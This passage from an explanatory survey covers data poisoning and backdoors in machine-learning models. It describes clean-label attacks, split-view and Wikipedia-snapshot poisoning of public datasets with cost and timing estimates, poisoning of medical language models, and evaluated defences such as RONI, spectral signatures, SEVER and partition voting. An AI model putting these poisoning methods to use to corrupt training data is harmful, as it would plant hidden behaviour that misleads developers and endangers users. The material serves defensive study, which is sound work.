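The attack succeeded every time partly because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training pictures (1,801), so it could fit every picture exactly, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues say that 100% success is not generally possible. When they let all the layers of a smaller network change, one poisoned picture was no longer enough. The earlier layers adapted until the altered picture's features no longer resembled the target's, and the boundary stayed where it was. With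 about 50 poisoned pictures for each target, the attack succeeded in up to 60% of attempts.

The attack also required detailed knowledge of the network and its parameters, though not of the training data. An attacker could plausibly have that knowledge when a project starts from a public network, as many do. Later work relaxed both conditions. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) describes poisoned pictures that also worked on networks unknown to the attacker. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks trained from scratch. According to Vassilev and colleagues, though, researchers have tested nearly all of these targeted methods only on images. A changed word in a sentence is harder to hide than a tiny change to a pixel.

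Pretraining a language model offers no comparable protection from labels, because whoever writes a page supplies the correct answers along with the text.

### Getting poison into public datasets

All of these experiments assume that the poison reaches the sample. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider with little money could ensure that it does, both of which depend on timing.

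One attack exploits the delay between listing a picture and downloading it. LAION-400M lists the web addresses of about 408 million captioned pictures. Some of these addresses lapse each year, and whoever buys one can show a different picture to everyone who downloads the dataset later. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different things at the same address. They calculated that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, would have cost $60.

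New datasets had the same problem. COYO-700M, an index of about 747 million pictures, came out while the team was writing the paper. On the day of its release, an attacker could have bought the addresses of 0.1% of its pictures for less than $1,000. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, and some addresses had lapsed in the meantime.

The attack works only if people still download the old indexes. To check whether they do, the team bought six lapsed addresses for each of ten datasets, returned an error message to every visitor, and recorded the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

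Researchers tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M. An attacker who buys a picture's web address can replace the picture but not its caption, which stays fixed in the index. The researchers therefore chose pictures whose captions already suited the attack and whose addresses would have cost $1,000 in total. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the result. In 60% of attempts, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they wanted. When the aim was to make a safety filter reject a harmless picture as indecent, more than 90% of attempts succeeded.

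The other way is to edit Wikipedia articles just before they are copied into a snapshot. Developers usually download these snapshots instead of copying the live encyclopedia. Wikipedia produced them twice a month by going through the articles in a fixed order. Editors remove most vandalism quickly, but a false edit that is on the page when the snapshot reaches it stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues could predict when the snapshot would reach most articles to within about 30 minutes, and found that around a third of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

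The Wikipedia figure is less certain than the others. For ethical reasons, the team made no edits and estimated it from records of past edits. The estimate leaves out blocks on suspicious accounts and limits on how fast one person can edit, which the team accepts would probably keep a real attacker well below it. Even a small fraction of 6.5% would be a larger share than the 0.00025% in their image experiment, although that experiment used a different kind of model and is weak evidence about text.

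The team also looked for signs that someone had already tried the first method. They searched two of the datasets for web addresses that had new owners and now showed different images. The only match belonged to a trader in expired addresses, who was using it to show an advertisement. They found no evidence of an attack.

After the team contacted the maintainers, six datasets began to publish a SHA-256 hash for each picture, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if even one pixel changes. The team also added an option to the most popular download program that checks each picture against its hash and discards any that don't match. They told Wikipedia about the problem and suggested ways to make snapshot timing less useful to attackers, but report no change to its procedure. Three more datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

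A strict hash check would discard a lot of usable data. CC3M, one of the six datasets, originally listed 3.3 million pictures, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million of those matched the original files. Websites routinely resize and recompress their pictures, so the other 1.8 million were probably almost all harmless, but a strict check would discard them. A matching hash also shows only that a file has not changed since the maintainer recorded it, so the check would miss a picture that was already poisoned by then.

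Carlini and colleagues see no comparable remedy for a general crawl of the web, because there is no trusted original to compare the crawled pages with. An attacker can poison such a crawl without a lapsed address, just by publishing a page that the crawler finds and the developer's filters accept.

### False medical claims in training text

Text can do harm without a trigger or a hidden pattern if people believe what the model learned from it. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated such an attack by planting false medical information in a popular dataset for training language models. According to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the US government patient safety website PSNet, even a small amount of false information was enough to produce harmful models that could endanger patients.

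*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 review, also notes the finding that corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks. A patient will come across the falsehoods in these models just by asking about the affected medicine, whereas the backdoor in the toy spam filter needs a secret phrase.

The physician Babatunde Carew considers the study's use of a single training dataset a significant limitation. The researchers also planted the text themselves, so they measured the harm it does once it is in the sample, not how hard it is to get it there. Misinformation can also enter a sample without an attacker, and a model can learn an honest mistake as easily as a deliberate lie. *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs*, a trade-press account of the study, stresses that misinformation persists in datasets copied from the web.

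Attackers can also poison smaller samples, such as fine-tuning sets. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on poisoned examples manipulated both open and commercial models on three medical tasks. The attacker needs access to the fine-tuning set, which a hospital or software company can guard more closely than the web.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

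Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world and list only a few documented cases, including the 2016 attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to change what Gmail's spam filter had learned. In a third case, someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform so that VirusTotal, a malware-detection service, would misclassify that family. All three systems kept learning after release from material that strangers sent them.

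Of the three cases, Tay shows the clearest sign of an effect on the model, because its behaviour changed in public. But the evidence is mixed, because Tay would also repeat sentences on request, and an offensive message it repeated this way is not evidence of what it had learned. For Gmail and VirusTotal, the taxonomy describes what the attackers did and wanted but does not measure how much the models changed.

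More recent campaigns target the material developers collect from the web. Nightshade, a free tool from researchers at the University of Chicago, makes small changes to a picture so that an image generator trained on many such pictures will confuse one subject with another. The researchers demonstrated this on models they trained themselves, and artists have since used the tool on work they publish online. Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, asks website owners to pass corrupted text to AI companies' crawlers.

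No published test appears to show that either campaign changed a commercial model. The number of downloads or participating websites indicates at most how much altered material is available. A developer may never collect that material or may filter it out, and whatever remains may have too little effect to notice. Outsiders can rarely tell which of these happened, because companies seldom disclose what their samples contain.

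The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian news in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that popular chatbots had repeated false claims from the network, and that some of the answers linked to its pages. The links suggest that a chatbot with web search may have found the page after the user asked the question and summarised it. This would be a simpler explanation than poisoned training, which many commentators thought the report proved, and it would mean that the model itself had learned nothing from the network.

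A tester could check whether a false claim came from search or training by turning off the search function and asking again. If the claim disappears, it came from the search, but if it remains, the model probably learned it in training, though perhaps from another site that made the same claim. The source affects the remedy because blocking a website stops a chatbot from retrieving its pages but does not remove what a model has already learned from them. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* says that hostile instructions hidden in retrieved pages are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for tools that search or act on a user's behalf.

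## The case for protecting the data

Once a model has learned from an attacker's examples, blocking their source no longer helps. The developer has to find the examples, delete them and usually train the model again, which takes about as much computation as the first training run. People who want to protect the data argue that keeping the poison out takes much less. One filter for a language model's pretraining text, described below, used an estimated 0.83% of the computation that went into training. At that rate, filtering the data for every run saves as much computation as it uses if it prevents one repeated run in every 120.

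A clean sample is also useful whatever model the developer trains on it. A company can replace its spam filter with a neural network and keep the same checked messages, whereas a defence built into the old learning method may not carry over. The checks also improve the ordinary quality of the data. Records that help to trace poison also allow splits by sender and date, and a team that reviews suspicious labels will find honest mistakes among them. This gain in quality is probably the best argument for protecting the data, since it holds even if nobody attacks the sample.

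### What integrity controls prove

An example's provenance record should also name whoever labelled or changed it. The record is most useful after something has gone wrong. If a company learns that an intruder used a contractor's account to enter false labels in March, it can look up that account's labels and recheck only those. But the record shows only what somebody entered, and a false entry looks the same as a true one. CNIL recommends checking the reliability of sources and annotations when the data arrives, and repeating the check for as long as the data might change.

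A cryptographic hash, such as the SHA-256 hashes that some image datasets now publish, gives firmer evidence, but only about whether a file has changed since it was hashed. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, so a file that matches is almost certainly unchanged. It may still have been bad when it was hashed. Suppose a maintainer copies and hashes an encyclopedia article after a vandal edits it but before editors repair it. The vandalised version will pass the check, and the repaired one will fail it.

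The hashes themselves need protection, because if an attacker replaces both a file and its published hash, the new file will pass the check. A maintainer can prevent this by freezing the dataset as a snapshot, listing the hash of every file and signing the list with a private key. Anyone can then verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves only that someone who held the private key approved exactly this list, so the signer may not have looked at the files, or may have stolen the key.

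A version log records each addition, deletion and correction, with the account that made it. A team can compare two versions of a dataset of a million messages and examine only the 300 that changed. CNIL also advises developers to record which version of the data each model learned from. If a team then finds poison in version 12, it knows which models to withdraw. An intruder who can rewrite the log can hide a change, so the people who edit the data should not be able to edit the log.

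Access limits reduce the number of people who can tamper with the sample, but they do not guarantee that its content is clean. If only five employees can write to the sample, any of them can still add poison, and the company's own crawler can still collect a poisoned web page.

Capping the number of examples from each source limits the damage an attacker can do, even if developers can't identify the attacker. If no source may contribute more than c examples and the attacker controls k sources, the sample contains at most c × k of the attacker's examples. Suppose an attack needs 250 messages. With a cap of 100 per sender, the attacker needs three senders, and with a cap of 10 they need 25. The lower cap also discards most of the mail from an honest customer who writes every day. Caps do little if new sources are cheap. If developers count each website as a source and a new web address costs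 $10, an attacker can get 25 sources for $250. Capping each owner's contribution would be safer, but owners are harder to identify.

### Reject On Negative Impact

Integrity controls can't distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones, so developers also need to check the content. For example, they can measure how each training example affects the model. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed such a test for SpamBayes, a popular spam filter, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), after showing how easily an attacker could make the filter useless.

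SpamBayes starts by giving each word w a score:

score(w) = N_H × N_S(w) / [N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w)]

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training sample, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. A score near 1 is evidence of spam. The filter then adjusts the scores of rare words and combines the most informative scores to classify the whole message.

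The attacker in the study sends spam full of ordinary words, and the victim correctly labels it as spam. Take a word that occurs in 5 of 5,000 spam messages and 20 of 5,000 legitimate ones. Its spam score is 5/25, or 0.2. Adding 101 attack messages that contain the word raises its score to about 0.84. When attack messages made up 1% of the sample, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure understates the size of the attack, because each message was enormous. At 2% of the messages, the attack contained more than six times as many words as the rest of the sample, so a limit on message length would probably have stopped this version.

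The team's defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), trains the filter with and without a candidate message and rejects the message if it does too much harm. The comparison needs a trusted holdout, which is a small, closely checked set of examples kept out of training. Nelson and colleagues drew 20 messages for training and 50 for validation from the mail the filter already had, and did this five times. For each draw, they trained one filter on the 20 messages and another on those 20 plus the candidate, then compared the two filters' errors on the 50 validation messages.

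Suppose the five filters trained without the candidate make 6, 5, 7, 6 and 6 errors, and the five trained with it make 13, 12, 14, 11 and 15. The candidate adds seven errors on average, so the developer rejects it if the limit is 5.5.

In Nelson and colleagues' test, RONI caught every attack message and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message reduced the filter's correct verdicts on legitimate mail by an average of at least 6.8, while ordinary spam reduced them by at most 4.4. The researchers call these experiments preliminary, and since they could see both groups before proposing a threshold, the gap might be narrower on fresh mail. The tiny training sets also helped, because a single message can noticeably change a filter trained on 21 messages but usually not one trained on 10,001.

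A narrower attack aims to make the victim miss one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words likely to appear in that message. With 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the target's words was enough to change the filter's classification of 60% of targets. RONI could not distinguish these attack messages from ordinary spam, because the message they affect has not arrived yet and the holdout may contain nothing like it. A backdoor would escape detection for the same reason, unless a message in the holdout happened to contain the trigger.

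### Poison that works only in groups

If RONI tests one example at a time, it may miss an attack even when the holdout contains the attacker's target. The filter classifies a message by a vote among the five most similar messages, so three poisoned messages near the target can decide the result. Adding only one of them to a clean sample doesn't change the result, so RONI accepts all three.

Testing by removal doesn't solve the problem. If the attacker has added four poisoned messages, the developer can remove any one of them and the other three will still outvote the honest ones, so each message again seems to have no effect. The attack in *Poison Frogs* that needed about 50 altered pictures is a real case of poison that works only in groups.

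The developer could test groups of messages instead, but a sample of 10,000 messages contains about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. It is more practical to use the provenance record and leave out one source at a time, which takes only 200 tests for 200 sources. This finds a group that came from a single source but probably misses one that the attacker spread over many.

Even testing single examples becomes slow. With five trainings per candidate, a sample of 10,000 messages needs 50,000 trainings, plus five shared baselines. SpamBayes can do this quickly because each training only counts the words in 21 messages. If each training took a minute, one machine would need about 35 days for the same check, and about 950 years for a corpus of 100 million documents. In a large model, one document's effect is also likely to be smaller than the random variation between two training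 runs, so the result might be worthless.

### Spectral signatures

Another kind of check compares all the examples that share a label. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) uses the features that a network calculates from each picture. If an attacker adds pictures of planes with one altered pixel and labels them as birds, the pixel is the best available evidence for the label. Training therefore strengthens whatever features respond to the pixel, which moves the poisoned pictures' features away from those of the genuine birds. The method needs these learned features, since the signal was too weak to detect when the team tried it on the pictures themselves.

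The algorithm first trains a network on the whole suspect sample. For each label, it then works out the features R(x) of every example and their average R̂. Next it finds the direction v in which the features vary most around that average. In mathematical terms, v is the top right singular vector of the table whose rows are R(xᵢ) − R̂. Each example gets an outlier score:

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)²

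Each example's score is its squared distance from the average, measured along v. The algorithm removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

Suppose one class has 95 clean pictures and 5 poisoned ones, each with two features. The clean pictures scatter around (0, 0) with a variance of 1 in every direction, and the poisoned ones scatter in the same way around (12, 0). The average of all 100 pictures is (0.6, 0). The variance is about 7.8 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so v lies along the first axis. A poisoned picture at (12, 0) scores about 130, while a clean one at (−2, 0) scores about 7.

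Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups almost completely if the squared distance between the groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. With σ² = 1, the condition requires the averages to be about 11 apart when 5% of the class is poisoned, and about 35 apart when 0.5% is. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, though it suggests that rarer poison is harder to find.

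The team tested the method on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 5,000 training pictures in each of ten classes. The table gives some of the results, including the share of backdoored test pictures that the network put in the attacker's class before and after the clean-up.

| Attack | Poisoned pictures added | Success before (%) | Poisoned pictures left | Success after (%) | Same pictures, clean network (%) |
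|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane as bird | 250 | 74.2 | 57 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Plane as bird | 500 | 89.8 | 7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Car as cat | 250 | 83.3 | 24 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Car as cat | 500 | 92.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Horse as deer | 250 | 99.3 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Horse as deer | 500 | 99.9 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The attack with the most poison remaining was also the least successful initially. That makes sense, because a network that has only partly learned the trigger represents it with weaker features. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 92% and 93% throughout.

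A varied class could hide poisoned pictures, so the team merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and added poisoned pictures of cars to it. The algorithm still removed all of them. When the team instead labelled pets as cars, at most six poisoned pictures remained. However, none of these attacks was designed to evade this check.

Someone has to estimate how many pictures might be poisoned, because the algorithm removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With an estimate of 250, it removes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all. At least 3,500 of those are clean, which is 7% of the honest sample. They are the most unusual pictures along v, and the average accuracy would hardly show the loss of a few rare cases. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a paper on federated training, describes a version that flags only scores far above the average instead of removing a fixed number.

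The method also weakens the argument about cost. It trains the model once to find the poison and again to remove it, which roughly doubles the cost of training. This may be acceptable for a small image network or for models that process program code, where researchers have since applied the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) shows why they wanted a defence for code models, as every attack it tested succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

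### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) describes a related method. A network may give a clean picture of a bird and a poisoned picture of a plane the same label, but it relies on different features for each, so the outputs of its last hidden layer should differ. After training, the developer collects these outputs for every example with a given label and compresses them to a few dimensions. The standard k-means algorithm then divides them into two clusters. It places two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

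As *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, k-means produces two clusters whether or not the sample contains poison. The developer therefore has to judge whether the division means anything. One measure is the silhouette score. For each example it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other examples in the same cluster and b is the average distance to those in the other cluster. If a is 1 and b is 10, the score is 0.9 and the clusters are well apart. If a is 4 and b is 5, the score is only 0.2, and k-means may simply have cut one cloud in half.

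A high score can still have an innocent cause, such as a class that contains both sparrows and ostriches. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that the scores of clean sets of pictures overlapped with those of sets that included backdoored ones, and many clean sets scored near the top. Those backdoors had arisen in ordinary training without an attacker, so planted ones might be easier to separate. The 2021 overview reports that when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture, the clean and poisoned examples lie too close together for clustering to separate them. Tran and colleagues had good results with single-pixel triggers on the same dataset, so their score may find some poison that clustering misses.

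### Sending doubtful examples to a person

A person can recognise many kinds of poison that a program would miss, but reading 10,000 messages at 30 seconds each takes 83 hours. Active learning, which Vallet lists alongside RONI as a protection against poisoning, uses a program to choose which examples a person should label, usually those whose predicted labels are least certain. For example, the reviewer would see a message with an estimated 51% chance of being spam but not one with a 99% chance.

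This is a good way to improve an unpoisoned sample, because the reviewer spends time on the cases that are hardest for the model. It is less suited to finding poison, because a model that has learned a backdoor is typically confident about the poisoned examples, so the program would pass over them. A developer can instead send the reviewer the examples with the highest spectral scores. In the CIFAR-10 case, checking all 3,750 suspect pictures at five seconds each would take about five hours, and the reviewer could put most of the clean ones back.

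The reviewer would notice a plane labelled as a bird, but not the correctly labelled dog in *Poison Frogs*.

### Filtering a subject out of pretraining text

The methods that sort examples by label are hard to apply to a language model's pretraining text, which may run to hundreds of millions of unlabelled documents, but developers can filter it by subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a filter could keep a model from learning about biological weapons. It used a public set of multiple-choice questions on related biology as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

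Their filter has two stages, so that the second, which needs more computation, processes little text. The first stage looks for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged and go straight into the sample. A small classifier examines the rest and removes those it rates as too close to the subject. The classifier accounts for the 0.83% of training computation mentioned earlier, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors. The team also tried a stricter version without the classifier, which removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the total.

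O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a test with four options per question, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone and used a second test in which the model rated each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test. The team saw no loss of performance on unrelated subjects.

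Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further to restore the knowledge that filtering removed. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject. The team concedes that this is not much in absolute terms, since someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, but argues that good training text may be hard to obtain. The filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer if someone supplied it along with the question.

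The main successor so far filters single tokens. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) point out that when a harmless document contains a few unwanted sentences, a filter for whole documents must either keep them or discard the entire document. They chose medicine as the unwanted subject and used a classifier with 224 million parameters to mark the medical tokens. They then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, either leaving the marked tokens in place but excluding them from the training error, or replacing them with a blank marker.

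Replacing the tokens worked best. An unfiltered model could match the largest filtered model's performance on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When the team removed whole documents instead, an unfiltered model needed about 1/30. Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse in biology, the nearest subject the team wanted to keep, but not noticeably worse elsewhere. Running the classifier took a small fraction of the computation used for pretraining.

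Rathi and Radford also measured how much further training on medical text it took to undo each safeguard. For the largest model, undoing token replacement took 13 times as much text as undoing a leading method for making a trained model forget, while undoing document removal took only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found a far larger advantage for document removal, although the two teams used different subject matter, models and rival methods.

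Only developers who train a model from the beginning can apply these filters easily. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that curating the data takes large datasets, a lot of computation and access to the training process. A hospital that adapts a public model can check its own fine-tuning set but cannot filter the text that someone else used to pretrain the model.

Unwanted subject matter is also much easier to filter out than disguised poison. Text about medicine contains medical words, and a developer can collect thousands of known examples to train a classifier on. Poisoned documents can be about anything, and the developer usually has no examples of them. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge in a small part of the sample but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. A backdoor is a behaviour rather than a body of knowledge,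 and neither team planted one to test whether its filter would help.

A filter's mistakes could also matter more with poison. Rathi and Radford's classifier disagreed with their labels on about 11% of tokens, and the model still learned very little medicine. When they added random errors to the classifier's output, even a small increase made the filter much less effective, but they could compensate by removing more text. A filter that catches 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents leaves 250 in the sample, and in one experiment 250 were enough to plant a backdoor.

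## The case for protecting the learning method

No check on the data catches every poisoned example, so people who want to protect the learning method assume that some will get in. They want a method whose results a few bad examples cannot change much, whatever those examples contain.

Such a learner doesn't have to recognise poison, which matters because attackers adapt. In *Run-Off Election*, Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) describe a history in which stronger attacks quickly break each new defence. A proof about the learning method also covers attacks not yet invented, as long as the attacker poisons no more examples than the proof allows.

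### The median and federated training

Suppose a sample holds 990 honest values that average 10, and an attacker adds 10 values of 1,000. The mean rises to (990 × 10 + 10 × 1,000) / 1,000 = 19.9. The median, the middle value when all are sorted, moves only five places up the list of honest values. If the attacker used values of a million instead, the mean would pass 10,000, but the median would move no further. The attacker would need about half of the sample to control the median completely. Statisticians call the study of methods that resist bad data in this way robust estimation.

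In federated training, the server can use the median directly because participants send it numbers. It takes the median for each parameter separately. Suppose nine participants propose raising a parameter by about 0.1 and an attacker proposes lowering it by 50. Using the mean of the ten proposals would lower the parameter by about 4.9, while using the median would raise it by about 0.1.

Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have designed many robust rules for combining updates, most of which try to identify and exclude harmful ones. They add that a motivated attacker can get past these rules by designing updates that satisfy them. In the example, the attacker could propose a change of 0.05 instead of −50, which would look like an honest participant's update. A median also ignores an honest participant with unusual data, such as the only hospital that treats a rare disease.

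Taking the median of each number separately works less well when there are many numbers. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sever* that most classical robust methods either fail in this situation or handle only outliers that obviously differ from the rest. Suppose a spam filter has 5,116 weights and an attacker can shift each one by only 0.01. Together, the shifts move the weights a distance of 0.01 × √5,116, or about 0.7, which may be enough to change how the filter classifies many emails.

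### Trimmed loss and SEVER

Another way to limit the influence of bad examples is to ignore those that the model fits worst. A trimmed loss averages only the m smallest losses in a sample of n:

L_trim = (1/m) × [ℓ₍₁₎ + … + ℓ₍ₘ₎]

Here ℓ₍₁₎ is the smallest loss, ℓ₍₂₎ the next smallest, and so on. In practice, the training program can fit the model, leave out the n − m examples with the largest losses, fit it again and repeat.

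Trimming high-loss examples works if the poison contradicts what the model learns from everything else, as a few wrong labels among thousands of similar messages would. It fails if the model has already learned the poison. Once the toy spam filter has learned that the nonsense phrase means "legitimate", it classifies all 50 poisoned messages correctly, so their losses are small and trimming keeps them. Diakonikolas and colleagues confirmed in experiments that coordinated outliers often have lower losses than the honest data.

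Their algorithm, SEVER, uses gradients instead of losses. An example's gradient lists how its loss would change if each weight changed slightly, so it describes how hard the example pulls on the weights and in which direction. The steps are:

1. Fit the model to the sample in the usual way.
2. Calculate the gradient gᵢ of each example and the average gradient ḡ.
3. Find the direction v in which the gradients vary most around that average.
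4. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((gᵢ − ḡ) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and return to step 1.

The score has the same form as in the spectral signatures method, but uses gradients instead of features. SEVER also deletes examples, so it could be classed as protecting either the data or the method. Li and colleagues list it among the defences that act during training.

SEVER uses gradients because the pulls of all the examples cancel out once an ordinary fit is complete. If 990 honest messages pull a weight upwards by one unit on average, 10 poisoned ones must pull it downwards by 99 units on average to keep it from moving. A small group can hold the model in the wrong place only by pulling hard and in the same direction, and the score measures this combined pull. SEVER can therefore find some groups that a test of single examples would miss.

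Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a bound on the poison's remaining effect that is proportional to σ√ε, where ε is the poison share and σ measures the spread of the honest gradients. Raising the poison share from 1% to 4% doubles the bound, which does not depend on the number of weights. For simple models, the bound implies that the average error is close to the best possible. It implies less for neural networks, and it does not guarantee that any model will classify a particular message correctly.

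The team tested SEVER on a spam filter trained on 4,137 emails from the Enron corpus. Without poisoned data, the filter misclassified 3% of test emails. With 1% poisoned data, the worst of the attacks raised the error to 7.34% with SEVER, compared with 13.43% to 20.48% with simpler defences. In a separate test on artificial data, removing the training points with the highest loss left an error above 30% when the attacker added 1.5% poisoned data.

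SEVER did worse at first with 3% poison on the Enron emails, where its error reached 13.53%. In six of 48 attacks, the filter initially classified some of the poisoned emails correctly, so those emails did not influence its training and SEVER could not detect them. After SEVER removed the other poisoned emails, the filter began to misclassify the remaining ones, and the scores SEVER gave them rose. A third round of removal reduced the error in all six cases to 7.4% or less.

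The method also helped on a drug-design dataset, where the model predicts a number. With 10% poison, the mean squared error was 1.42 with the method, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 with the simpler defences and 1.23 without poison. Once there was enough poison, most of the simpler defences did worse than no defence, because they removed clean data and so raised the proportion of poison in the remaining data.

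These results somewhat overstate how well SEVER would work in practice. The team used the true share of poisoned examples to decide how many to remove and tuned one setting on clean data, but a developer under attack has neither that figure nor clean data. The models were also linear, so the experiments provide little evidence about large neural networks.

### Partition and vote

SEVER's proof is about average performance, but a company that expects a targeted attack wants to know whether a particular answer is safe. A certificate proves that a given prediction cannot change if an attacker poisons at most a stated number of training examples. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) describes voting among models as the most popular way to obtain such proofs. Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced the standard version in *Deep Partition Aggregation*.

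The developer divides the sample into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and takes the majority prediction. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself, so adding one example never moves another to a different part. For pictures, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder. They also sort the examples and fix the random numbers used in training, so that training on the same part always produces the same model.

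One inserted example can therefore affect only one model. The proof assumes the worst case, in which that example gives the attacker complete control over the model's vote. Suppose 100 models vote on a message, with 70 for "spam" and 30 for "legitimate". Each inserted example can move at most one vote from "spam" to "legitimate". After 19 insertions the vote is at worst 51 to 49, and the message is still classified as spam.

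A twentieth insertion could produce a tie. Levine and Feizi number the classes in advance and give ties to the lower number, so the certificate is 20 if "spam" has the lower number and 19 if "legitimate" does. In general it is

ρ = ⌊(n_c − max(n_d + t_d)) / 2⌋

where n_c is the number of votes for the winning class and n_d the number for another class d. The term t_d is 1 if d would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The maximum is over all the other classes, and the brackets mean rounding down.

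Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. The altered picture may have a different pixel total and so move to another part, which changes the models trained on both parts. A certificate of 19 therefore covers only 9 altered examples.

The certificate doesn't assume that the sample is clean. If the sample already contains up to 19 inserted messages, deleting them would not change the verdict. The proof also applies to backdoors, since the developer can count the votes on a message that contains the trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this works only if the trigger doesn't fool models trained on data without poison.

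A certified answer can still be wrong, because 100 models can make the same mistake. Researchers therefore report the share of test cases for which the vote is both correct and certified against a given number of changes. The last column of the table gives the largest number of insertions or deletions at which this share is still half. MNIST contains handwritten digits and GTSRB contains German road signs.

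| Dataset and training pictures | Models | Accuracy of a single model (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
| MNIST, 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 50 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 250 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| GTSRB, 39,209 | 50 | 73.9 | 89.2 | 20 |
| GTSRB, 39,209 | 100 | 35.6 | 55.9 | 4 |

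With k models, the certificate cannot exceed k/2, so a large certificate needs many models. But each model then learns from fewer examples, and a kind of example that occurs three times can reach at most three models. On CIFAR-10, dividing the sample into 250 parts left about 200 pictures for each model, and the models became so inaccurate that the certificate got smaller.

The method did well on digits, which a network can learn from a few dozen examples. On CIFAR-10, the 9 certified changes amount to 0.018% of the sample. The vote's accuracy of 70.2% is also far below the 92% to 93% that Tran and colleagues measured on the same dataset, although they used a different network.

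The results are much better if the attacker can change only the labels. Each model can then learn features from all the pictures, without their labels, and use the labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the vote was right on 89.0% of test pictures, and for half of the test pictures it withstood 392 changed labels. This suits a company that trusts its pictures but not the contractors who label them.

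### Better certificates for images

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each training example in several models and chooses the overlaps so that robustness to poisoning can still be proved. Rezaei and colleagues changed the voting instead. The first round of their run-off election finds the two classes with the most votes. In the second round, every model votes for whichever of the two it scored higher.

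Suppose 40 of 100 models vote for "cat", 35 for "dog" and 25 for other classes. In an ordinary vote, "cat" leads by 5, which gives a certificate of 2. If 20 of the other 25 models prefer "cat" to "dog", "cat" wins the second round 60 to 40, and the attacker needs about 10 changes to reverse the result. The final certificate may be smaller, because the attacker could also interfere with the first round.

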